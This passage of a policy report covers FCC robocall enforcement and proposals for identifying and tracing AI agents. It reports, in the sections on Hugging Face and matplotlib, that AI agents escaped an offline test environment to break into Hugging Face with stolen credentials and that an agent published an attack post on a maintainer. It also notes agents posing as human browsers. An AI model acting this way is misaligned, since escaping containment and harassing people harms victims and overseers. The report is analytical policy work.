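Techdirt's *FCC, State Action Nets An Amazing 80% Reduction* reports that YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that car warranty robocalls fell by 80%. The FCC put the fall at 99%, but it seems to have counted only calls from Cox and Jones's group, while YouMail counted warranty calls from everyone. YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, said the group's calls were "down to near zero" and that the remaining calls came from other people.

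Both figures can be right. If the group made about 81% of all warranty calls, and other callers made as many calls as before, a 99% fall in the group's calls would reduce the total by 80%. But the FCC didn't say in its announcement which months it compared or where its count came from, so YouMail's figure is safer to use.

The group may also have shrunk a lot before July 2022. Its five billion calls in three months of 2021 averaged about 55 million a day. Quilici put the remaining warranty calls at 500,000 to a million, presumably per day. If those were the 20% that survived, the total just before the crackdown was only 2.5 to 5 million a day, less than a tenth of the 2021 rate. The FCC likewise cited "millions" of calls a day in its notice. These numbers come from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the crackdown ended an operation that had already shrunk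 well below its peak.

It is also unclear which measure caused the fall. Techdirt links it to Ohio's lawsuit, while the FCC links it to its own order. The lawsuit, the letters and the order all came within two weeks, so monthly call data can't separate their effects.

### Panamanian companies run from California

The case was only partly a success against an offshore operator. The FCC's notice lists people in Panama and Budapest among the group's members, but Cox and Jones, its leaders, lived in southern California, and two of their associates lived in Texas. An American court could therefore order the leaders to stop and jail them for contempt if they refused, which it could not have done to the owner of a call centre in India.

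But living within reach of the courts had not stopped Cox and Jones before. Both were already under lifetime telemarketing bans after lawsuits by the FTC and the state of Texas, yet the group still made billions of calls. Those calls nearly disappeared only after the FCC turned to the phone companies. This is some evidence that blocking did more than another lawsuit alone would have done.

The group was also unusually easy to isolate. The FCC later listed four of the eight phone companies that received letters (Fugle, Geist, Mobi and Virtual Telecom) as names under which the group itself did business. Other phone companies could therefore recognise much of the group's traffic by which company had handed it to them, even though the caller IDs kept changing. A foreign call centre that buys service from ordinary wholesalers is harder to isolate because its calls are mixed with everyone else's.

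The FCC has a weaker tool for groups that really are based abroad. In May 2024 it began officially classifying some of them as threats, starting with one it calls Royal Tiger. The classification does not itself require anyone to block a call. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is meant to help foreign partners recognise such groups before their calls reach American networks.

### The student loan order

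In December 2022 the FCC issued a similar order against Urth Access, a company it linked to about 40% of the student loan robocalls made that October. It later reported that student loan scam calls had fallen 88% from one month to the next.

The order can't have caused all of that fall directly. Blocking a company that makes 40% of the calls reduces the total by 40% at most. Other callers may have stopped because they feared being blocked next. Courts had also halted the Biden administration's loan forgiveness plan in November, so recordings about loan forgiveness had become less believable. A one-month comparison can't show whether the calls came back.

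### How removal from the register works

The FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD) in April 2021. To file, a phone company fills in an online form, uploads its plan for preventing illegal robocalls and certifies that the information is true. By July 2026 the database held more than 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's proposed rules, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

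Suppose company X passes its calls to company Y. Y may accept them only while X is in the register. Once the FCC removes X, Y and every other American phone company must refuse all of X's calls, legal and illegal, except emergency calls such as those to 911. X can still sign up customers, but it has nowhere to send their non-emergency calls.

The rule covers only calls that one company receives directly from another. If company Z breaks the rule and accepts X's calls, the companies after Z may not notice, because Z is still registered. The FCC, for example, brought a case against Voxbeam for apparently accepting calls from an unregistered foreign company.

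The FCC has a slower and a faster procedure for removing companies. For most defects in a filing, it sends a notice, then an order that gives the company 14 days to fix the problem or explain itself, and then removes the company. For wilful violations, it skips a step and allows 10 days. Some early cases were easy to judge. In one, the company had uploaded an unrelated tax document instead of a plan.

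### The mass removals of August 2025

In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 companies to correct their filings or justify staying in the register. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 companies, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback as an originating provider, a gateway provider or a company that didn't respond. On 25 August it removed another 1,203. The law firm alert *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) notes that the second order took effect immediately.

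Robocalls fell that autumn, but the decline had begun before the removals, and by July 2026 YouMail's total was back to its July 2025 level. Scam and telemarketing calls were still lower than a year earlier, so the removals may have had some lasting effect that doesn't show in the total. However, the removals were not the only measure taken in August 2025, when 51 attorneys general also sent warning letters to 37 phone companies.

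The FCC writes that its removals from the register have been "effective at removing bad actor and non-compliant providers' filings", but it has not published an estimate of how many illegal calls they prevented.

### Why removing 1,388 companies may change little

Many of the removed companies probably carried few calls or none. The FCC removed all 1,388 because their filings lacked required information, without showing that each one carried illegal traffic. If they all came from the 2,411 companies that received the warning, 58% of those companies failed to correct their filings in eight months, even though they stood to lose access to the network. A company with paying customers would have had a strong reason to respond, unlike one that had closed or never started.

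Traceback data also suggest that the 185 companies removed first were much more likely to matter than the 1,203 removed later. The Industry Traceback Group's investigations in 2024 identified only 714 phone companies, a small fraction of those in the register.

A robocaller whose phone company disappears can also switch to another. The register still has more than 11,000 filings, so the robocaller can keep calling even if only a few of the companies that filed are careless.

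The people behind a removed company can return too. One Owl Telecom, which the FCC acted against in 2023, had the same staff, internet addresses and customers as two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The FCC also suspects that some people keep "dummy" filings in reserve for companies that don't yet operate. A robocaller whose provider has been removed can start sending calls under one of these filings almost at once. If so, some of the companies the FCC removed for poor paperwork may have been spares. Removing them would not reduce current calls, but it could make the next cut-off harder to evade.

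### Mexico IP Phone

Later removals have involved fewer companies. The FCC (2026) cut off 14 on 2 September 2026 and eight more on 13 November for ignoring traceback requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Between those dates it removed only Mexico IP Phone, whose case shows how hard some companies try to look legitimate.

Despite its name, Mexico IP Phone gave an address in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The FCC's *Order to Show Cause* (2026) sets out what the company apparently did:

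- In August 2025 the state attorneys general warned it that it had accepted calls from unresponsive phone companies in at least 40 tracebacks. In December the FCC described it as "closely affiliated" with another company in carrying the fake Walmart calls that also brought down SK Teleco.
- On 4 February 2026 it filed an application for direct access to American phone numbers. It sent the document to the wrong place and did not pay the fee, so FCC staff never processed it.
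- On 24 February it renewed its entry in the register. It named itself as its own owner or manager, where the form requires a person, and did not mention the attorneys general's warning.
- On 25 February the administrator of American phone numbers told the FCC that the company had submitted an official-looking notice granting its application. The FCC had never issued it. The text and document number matched a genuine notice for an unrelated company, DayStarr.

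The forged notice gave 5 February as the approval date, one day after the application, although the real process takes at least 31 days. The administrator's check worked in this case, but a more careful forger might have chosen a believable date.

On 11 June the FCC gave the company 10 days to explain why it should stay in the register. *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (D'Attaray, 2026) reported that the FCC issued the removal order on 16 October and gave other phone companies two days to block the traffic. The order came more than 14 months after the attorneys general's warning.

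### Restricting access to phone numbers

Mexico IP Phone had good reason to want its own numbers. Calls from real numbers can properly receive an A-level signature, and a caller with thousands of numbers can replace each one when call-blocking software starts to flag it. The FCC (2025) says robocallers obtain large quantities of numbers to get around its protections.

Internet phone companies can get phone numbers directly from the administrator if the FCC authorises them. In 2023 the FCC began requiring new applicants to certify that they followed the robocall rules, and in December 2025 it extended the requirement to companies with older authorisations. It also asked how to take numbers back from a company that loses its authorisation, since a robocaller might otherwise keep using them.

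On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The new rules also require other internet phone companies to provide national security certifications (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). The plan described in *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (The Straits Times 2026) also targeted companies that use Huawei or ZTE equipment. China objects that the ban goes against agreements between the two countries' leaders (Hawkins 2026, *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers*).

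The effect on robocalls may be small. The case against the three carriers seems to rest at least as much on fears of spying as on scam calls. Phone numbers also pass through several levels of resellers, so a company without direct access may still get them from a reseller. A caller who spoofs a number doesn't need to obtain one.

Removing the carriers from the register would be more serious, because American companies could no longer accept calls with American numbers directly from them. In December 2025 the FCC ordered Hong Kong companies belonging to the three groups to explain why it should not remove them. A large carrier handles many ordinary calls, so cutting one off would disrupt far more legitimate traffic than cutting off a company like Mexico IP Phone.

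### Speed

A blocking order can be very quick once the FCC knows whom to name:

| Target | FCC's formal warning | Cut-off | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and Jones's group | 7 July 2022 | 21 July 2022 | 2 weeks |
| The 1,388 companies with poor filings | December 2024 | August 2025 | About 8 months |
| SK Teleco | 2 December 2025 | 12 June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Mexico IP Phone | 11 June 2026 | 16 October 2026 | About 4 months |

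These times exclude the investigation before the warning, which can take much longer. Cox and Jones's group had been making calls for at least four years. A mass removal is slow but takes much less work per company, because officials check a form instead of building a case about calls.

The FCC has shortened the deadline for the last step, blocking. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026), the FCC ordered phone companies in March 2026 to block Belthrough, which had not responded to a notice about suspected illegal traffic, and gave them 30 days to do it. By that autumn the usual period was two days. The shorter deadline gives robocallers less time to find another phone company, but it also leaves legitimate customers little time to switch.

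### Mistakes and appeals

A mass removal is more likely to hit a company whose only fault is a badly completed form. The FCC later let 35 of the 1,388 companies (about 2.5%) back into the register provisionally. In March 2026 it ordered them to correct their filings or face removal again (FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026)). The true number of mistaken removals could be higher, since a small company might have closed or changed its business before it could get back in.

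When a company is removed, its customers lose their service, and the FCC's rules don't clearly require anyone to warn them. The agency has proposed requiring the company to do so. That would help if the company is just careless, but one that has ignored the FCC for months seems unlikely to warn its customers.

Blocking orders also risk cutting off a lawful caller, because the FCC can issue one before it has proved that anyone broke the law. Its 2022 notice called the warranty calls "apparently unlawful", and it made its final findings more than a year later, when it imposed the fine. A mistake was unlikely in that case because there were billions of calls and many tracebacks, but it would be more likely with a smaller caller.

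A cut-off is also harder to resist than a fine, because it takes effect as soon as other phone companies obey the order. A removed company can ask the FCC to reconsider. It can also apply to return, but two FCC bureaus must consent. Meanwhile, it has no calls to carry and may run out of money.

The FCC has proposed cutting the 10-day period for wilful violations to five days, and has asked whether it should sometimes remove a company without first giving it a chance to respond. Removal without a response would make sense for a forged document or a stolen identity, but would be hard to justify for a missed traceback request, which may have gone to a spam folder.

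### Preventing a return

The warranty calls fell so sharply because one group made most of them, and new callers did not immediately take its place. Quilici said the authorities could move on to "the smaller fry", but each order against a small caller would stop fewer calls. Mass removals reach many companies, but the callers can then find other companies to carry their calls.

Cutting off callers and carriers depends on keeping the same people from coming back. The FCC's proposals of July 2026 would let officials hold a new filing until they have checked it if, for example, it shares an address, a manager or an email account with a removed company. This could delay honest companies that use the same office building as a removed company or hire the same consultant to file their forms.

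The FCC has also asked whether to ban individuals from the register, for a few years or permanently, so that they could not return under a new company name. For people abroad, this would work only if the FCC can identify them, and a person who has already used a stolen identity can use another.

Another idea is to require a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company can't. Someone who returned under a new name would have to persuade a bank to issue a new one each time. Like the bond proposed in Congress, this would make every new start cost money, even if the FCC didn't recognise the person behind it.

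## Identifying and tracing AI agents

Signing, tracing and blocking calls depend on knowing which company handed a call over. A website or bank that deals with an AI agent usually has only an internet address and whatever name the agent gives. Researchers and engineers have proposed ways to give agents an identity that others can check.

### The 2024 proposal

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggested giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to information such as safety documents, past incidents and any other instances that this one had created.

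In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents, possibly at several AI companies. Each sub-agent gives its ID to a telephone service, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent. They then find the user through the AI companies' logs, which they may need a warrant to get.

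Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the IDs might only save time, since the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' internet addresses. The scammer could also choose an AI company that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents privately. Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone service could respond by refusing to connect agents without an ID. That would move the duty to a company that the regulator may be able to reach, much as the FCC did with gateway providers.

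They also describe three ways to cheat: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a real ID to a different agent. Ordinary encryption and digital signatures can deal with the first two. Dealing with the third requires a way to tie the ID to what the agent sends.

### Signing a web request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on signatures for individual web requests. The project is called Web Bot Auth, and its main draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, and Major works at Google.

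Many bots now identify themselves by a name in each request, which anyone can copy, or by a published list of internet addresses. Cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers, so an address may not show whose bot it is. Under the draft, the company behind an agent creates a pair of keys, publishes the public key at a web address that serves as the agent's identity, and signs requests with the private key.

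A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. As Meunier and Major explain, the agent could still belong to anyone, could be harmful and could lack permission for what it requests. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The draft isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

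The minimum signature covers the website's name but not the particular page or action, so anyone who obtains a signed request can reuse the signature on the same website until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. It provides no way to revoke a stolen key. The owner can delete the key from the web address, but websites may keep accepting it until their stored copies expire.

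Many agents run on rented browsing platforms and act for individual users. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the platform signs these agents' requests. The signature identifies the platform, so an investigator who wants to find the user has to ask the platform.

### Registering the person behind an agent

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (August 2026) proposed a registry that would link agents to people or companies. Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and the other two work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Their proposal came out of a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies.

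An operator would register with a third party and receive a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier" for the agent. Like a licence plate, the identifier would mean little to most people who saw it, but the registry could link it to a legal person. The registry would also hold an "agent profile", with details such as the underlying model, the agent's test results, its permissions and who approved them. A website could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and disclose it only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm.

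In identity software, "pairwise" normally means that each website receives a different identifier for the same user. This protects privacy because websites can't match their records. It would also make a fraudster harder to notice, since one agent that cheated customers of ten banks would look like ten different agents until someone asked the registry.

Payments are a natural place to check an agent's identity. Hadfield and colleagues point to existing and proposed protocols that attach proof of the user's intent to a payment. For example, a bank could require a signed instruction from the customer allowing the agent to spend up to $50 on a toaster. This would help if an agent bought the wrong thing, but much less if a scammer persuaded the customer to approve the payment.

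Hadfield and colleagues add that payment protocols mostly standardise how agents transact and don't stop a rogue agent from accumulating money. They suggest restricting agents' access to payment systems and freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. But they recognise that strict rules could push agents towards cryptocurrency, which has no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment.

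### One request from registration to disclosure

Suppose a company called Refundly offers to claim refunds for pensioners, and its agent asks a bank for a $400 fee from a customer's account. This example combines the IETF's signatures with the proposed registry. The two projects are separate, but the IETF draft lets an agent sign extra information, which could include a registry identifier.

1. Refundly proves its legal identity to the registry. The registry issues an identifier for the agent, records its profile and places Refundly's name in escrow.
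2. Refundly creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address.
3. The agent sends the bank a payment request with the signature, the address of the public key, and a note of what the signature covers and when it expires. It also includes the registry identifier.
4. The bank fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the web address doesn't respond and the bank has no stored copy of the key, the bank should treat the request as unverified. It should not treat the signature as false.
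5. Because the request involves money, the bank asks the registry whether the identifier is valid and whether the agent may collect payments. It also asks for proof that the customer agreed to pay $400.
6. The bank makes the payment and keeps a record of the request.
7. The customer learns that there was never a refund and complains. The police get a court order, and the escrow holder discloses Refundly's name.

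The last step gives the police a name, but it may not lead to anyone they can arrest. Refundly could be a shell company, or its owner could have registered under a stolen identity, as some phone companies did in the FCC's register. A registry in another country might also ignore the court order. The system would therefore depend on how carefully the registry checked Refundly in step 1, and on whether the bank turned away agents without an identifier in step 5.

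### Comparison with call signing

| | Signed calls | Signed web requests | Proposed registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the credential | Approved certification authorities | Nobody; signers make their own keys | A third-party registry |
| Who has to use it | Phone companies, on the internet-based parts of their networks | Nobody | Nobody, unless a service demands it |
| What it vouches for | Which company signed and, at level A, the caller's right to the number | That the holder of a published key signed | That a legal person has registered the agent |
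| Whether it shows good conduct | No | No | No, though the profile could include test results |
| Who may refuse traffic without it | Phone companies; the FCC has proposed making them block most unsigned calls from other American companies | Each website | Each website, bank or other service |
| What happens to traffic without it now | Most calls still go through | Websites treat it as they did before | The registry doesn't exist yet |

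A missing signature is more informative on the phone network than on the web. An unsigned call has either crossed older equipment or passed through a company that didn't sign it. People's web browsers don't sign anything, and Meunier and Major stress that an unsigned request gives a website no information about the sender, not even whether it is a machine. An agent can pose as a person to avoid identification.

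A website that wants to refuse unsigned agents must therefore recognise them first. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect browsing agents, points out that agents can use their models' reasoning to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It argues that voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves. That is true of operators who want to hide, but such systems can still help stop impostors from using an honest company's name.

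Starting again under a new identity is also easier on the web, where a signer needs only a new address. A phone company that loses its token can no longer sign calls, although this rarely happens. The web draft has no equivalent of the A, B and C levels, so a bank can't tell from a browsing platform's signature whether the platform knows who its customer is.

One technical advantage of the web system is that the signature is part of the request and can pass through intermediate companies, while a call loses its signature on older phone equipment. A web intermediary can still break the signature if it rewrites the parts the signature covers.

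*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) raises a different problem. An ordinary scripted program can use an agent's credentials, so a valid signature doesn't prove that an AI model took part. This matters to a service meant only for AI agents, but much less to the police, who need to know who is responsible for the request.

### Adoption and standards in 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents published in February, found only one that signed its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. For 21 of the 30, the survey found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is AI. Six openly imitated the Chrome browser and used home or local internet addresses, which makes their traffic look human. One product, BrowserUse, was advertised as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

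More agents may have started signing since then, but *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (November 2026) still describes agents' declarations as a courtesy from their vendors and calls verifiable identity "the next problem for the agentic Web". Meanwhile, automated traffic keeps growing. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 Cloudflare report that more than half of internet traffic was no longer human.

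Official standards work is behind schedule. The IETF approved the Web Bot Auth group's charter in October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, the group planned to submit its signing standard for approval by April 2026 and its operational guidance by August. The group adopted the Meunier and Major draft only on 1 September, according to the IETF's document history. A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which signers can publish their identity, purpose and expected number of requests. This information would be self-reported.

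Even a finished standard would leave large gaps for law enforcement. The group's charter excludes identifying an agent's user, tracking which bots behave badly, and detecting bots that don't take part. It also excludes access to APIs, the interfaces between programs, which an agent that phones pensioners would probably use to place its calls. But a calling service usually requires an account to use its API, so it could check its customer's identity without waiting for the IETF.

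The phone industry had a legal deadline for signing calls, but Web Bot Auth has none. Hadfield and colleagues also want their system to start voluntarily, without a new law or government body. A voluntary system is easier to launch, but an operator who plans to commit fraud has no reason to join until banks and phone companies require it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded events. The company still didn't know which model the attacker had used, or whether it was hosted or downloaded. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

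Hugging Face later explained in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* that it had reconstructed the attacker's actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a temporary environment for running programs. Those logs showed in detail what the agent did, but the company had evidently not identified the operator from them by 16 July.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The technical report by OpenAI describes how the two companies made the connection:

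- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.
- On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. The same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, had also appeared in its own investigation.
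- On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

The two companies therefore identified the operator four days after the attack became public, about as long as the hypothetical five-company phone trace in an earlier section took to reach the border. The victim and the operator compared their records instead of following the attack from one company to the next. The operator was a well-known company that had kept good logs and was willing to come forward.

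A criminal operator would not have phoned the victim. The server name might have led investigators to OpenAI eventually, but a more careful attacker might not leave such a clue.

Agent IDs would probably not have helped much either. The agents had escaped from their test environment and used other people's login credentials. If they had also stolen somebody's signing key, the signature would have pointed to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too much on IDs could lead to false accusations, and recommend that investigators not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

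### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking him. The AI Incident Database, which dates the incident to 11 February, lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

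In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh examines the agent's public records on GitHub, the website where it offered its code. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that software was acting on its own, but he couldn't tell from the records who had started it. He asked the operator to contact him and prove ownership by sending him a unique code, then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts.

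According to The Decoder, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for building agents, in a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which would have limited what any one of them could find if asked to investigate.

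Tracing also helps determine what the operator was responsible for. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The operator's message history might have settled the question, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond the activity on GitHub. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* reported that the operator then deleted the virtual machine and the server.

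Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. A court order to GitHub or the hosting company might have produced a name. But the public still doesn't know who ran the agent, even though the operator chose to make contact.

### The records a traceback would need

To trace an agent that carries no ID, investigators would start with the website's log and ask the company behind each internet address who its customer was, much as they once traced calls one subpoena at a time. They would need some of these records:

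| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | General duty to keep it in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, with times and internet addresses | The website or service that the agent used | Which host or relay the agent came through | None |
| Customer account and connection logs | The hosting company or relay | Who rented the computer | None |
| Instructions and answers | Each model company | What the operator asked for | None |
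| Which customer sent a signed request | The browsing platform that signed it | Whose agent it was | None |
| Messages, settings and actions | The operator | Whether a person ordered the act | None |
| Link between an identifier and a legal person | The proposed registry | Who registered the agent | None |
| Payments and account holders | The bank | Who received the money | Yes |

Banks have to check who their customers are and keep records for set periods. Many other companies keep logs for billing or security, but they can usually decide what to store and when to delete it. An operator who runs a downloaded model leaves no record of that use with a model company.

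The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months, once those rules take effect. But many agents are not high-risk under the Act, and fraudsters are unlikely to comply.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report some incidents, such as those that cause ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. A reporting duty also helps only if the operator obeys the law and knows that its agent was involved.

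AI agents also have no equivalent of the phone industry's traceback group or its 24-hour deadline. A hosting company could wait for a court order, and the logs might be gone by the time the order arrived.

### Privacy and the burden on ordinary users

Records that identify fraudsters can also expose other users. A personal agent might book medical appointments, read the news and buy gifts, all under one ID. Chan and colleagues note that the times and details of an agent's activities could reveal its user even if the ID contains no name. Hackers could steal the database that links IDs to accounts, and governments could force companies to hand it over. Businesses could also use IDs to rank users or target their agents with advertising.

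To reduce the risk, Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to one person. A key that represents a company or product doesn't reveal which user is behind an agent, but investigators must then rely on the company's records to find out.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) is a draft that would let a website accept wanted bots and limit how many requests they make, without tying a request to a particular sender. This would suit a news site that only wants to avoid overload. It would be a poor basis for a traceback, because it aims to prevent the link between request and sender that an investigator needs.

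The burden could also fall on people who don't use agents. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people may have to prove to websites that they are not machines. Hobbyists who run their own agents could lose access to services if only large companies can easily issue IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing IDs through a free automated service similar to Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. This would keep the system open to hobbyists, but fraudsters could get IDs just as easily unless the service checked who was asking.

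Both proposals deal with this by requiring more identification when more is at stake. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to needing an ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring an ID for large payments and contact with people, while letting agents without one keep using other services, perhaps with limits. An agent could then read a train timetable anonymously but would need an ID to phone thousands of pensioners.

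Fraudsters could still borrow, buy or steal an ID. Chan and colleagues compare this to adults buying alcohol for minors, which is hard to prevent. But the lender would have something to lose, and the police could question a lender who lived in the regulator's country.

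## Domestic companies that an offshore AI agent depends on

An ID for AI agents is useful only if somebody turns away agents without one. Most other rules for operators abroad also need a company within the regulator's reach to carry them out. Such a company is an intermediary if the operator needs its service to reach people in the regulator's country.

The FCC's gateway rules relied on gateway providers being able to recognise and stop illegal traffic, and on callers needing those providers. Many callers then found ways around the gateway, such as using American front companies and SIM boxes.

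To run the fake refund scheme from the earlier example, an operator abroad needs a model, a computer to run the agent, a way to contact the pensioners and a way to receive the money. The scheme fails if any of these is missing, so a regulator can concentrate on whichever is hardest to replace.

### Model companies

A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice fraud more easily than a phone company can, because it receives the operator's instructions in words. It can refuse a request or close the account. But a fraudster doesn't have to mention fraud, and a request for a friendly phone script about a refund and its $400 processing fee could come from an honest business. The operator can also split the work among several companies, as the person behind the matplotlib agent did.

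The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the code of practice for these companies, which is voluntary, asks for extensive measures against misuse. They also argue that agents widen an existing gap in knowledge, because the model's maker, the company that builds an agent on it and the business that uses the agent each know different things.

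The United States has no general rule requiring model companies to check who their customers are, but its courts may decide how far these companies are responsible for harm. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) describes a case against Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the image-model company Stability AI. The plaintiffs say people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children.

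A California law also stops companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame.

### Downloadable models as a way around

If every model company refuses to serve an operator, the operator can download a model and run it privately. The best downloadable models tend to lag somewhat behind the best closed models, which only their makers can run.

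The gap hardly matters for phone fraud, since older models can already hold a conversation. It could matter more for software attacks that only the newest models can carry out, because the delay could give defenders time to fix the flaws those attacks exploit.

The makers of a downloadable model can train it to refuse harmful requests, but other people can retrain it. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026) said that many people with some knowledge of computer science can take an ordinary, well-behaved model and retrain it on pornography. Refusals by the large companies make sexual deepfakes harder to produce but don't prevent them.

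Downloadable models are the clearest difference from the phone network. A robocaller who loses one phone company has to find another willing to carry the calls. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it without anyone's permission, and the maker can't take it back. But the model still has to run somewhere, and the largest models need expensive chips that most operators would have to rent.

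### Cloud and hosting companies

A hosting company knows which account pays for a computer and can switch the computer off within minutes. It usually can't see what the customer is doing with the computer, so the most useful requirement may be that hosts find out who their customers are.

The US government proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep an account, much as banks do, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. A January 2021 executive order told the Commerce Department to draft rules for companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal three years later. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI rules, still described the proposal as not enacted in March 2025.

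The department did adopt a rule on remote computing in November 2026, but its export control bureau intends the rule to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping advanced chips (BIS 2026).

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

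The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule will push large data centres to find out who owns their biggest customers. It does little to identify fraudsters, who need a tiny fraction of that computing power and may have no connection with an embargoed country.

### McColo and the rebound in spam

Email spam offers the best-known test of what happens when a host disappears. Before that test, laws against the senders had achieved little. Issues in Science and Technology's *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* cites an estimate that 97% of spam broke the new federal spam law in 2004, the year after Congress passed it. Meanwhile, the internet company AOL saw a 10% increase in spam from overseas.

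McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California. Its customers included the people who controlled several of the largest botnets, networks of hijacked computers that they used to send spam. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, showed evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the rest of the internet. The companies cut McColo off on 11 November 2008, without an order from a court or regulator.

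The email security company IronPort measured a drop in spam of about two-thirds almost immediately after the disconnection. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but the drop was so large and sudden that the disconnection almost certainly caused it. Google, which filtered email for businesses, reported that spam was back at its earlier level in the second half of March 2009, about four months later. If spam recovered at a steady pace, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of spam at the normal rate.

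The spammers could recover because they had lost only their control computers, and the hijacked computers were still infected. McColo regained a connection for a few hours through another company that November, and one group used the time to move its control system to Russia.

An agent's operator could probably recover from losing a host faster than a botnet owner could, because the operator doesn't have to regain contact with a huge number of other people's computers. The operator still has the agent's software, and perhaps a downloaded model, and can copy both to a new host in hours. But McColo still supports looking for hosts that serve many offenders at once, since disconnecting that one company reduced spam worldwide.

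### App stores and DeepSeek in Italy

App stores can remove an operator's app from a whole country, but the agent in the refund example doesn't need an app, because it contacts its victims itself. App stores matter more for AI services that people choose to use, including ones that help them harm others.

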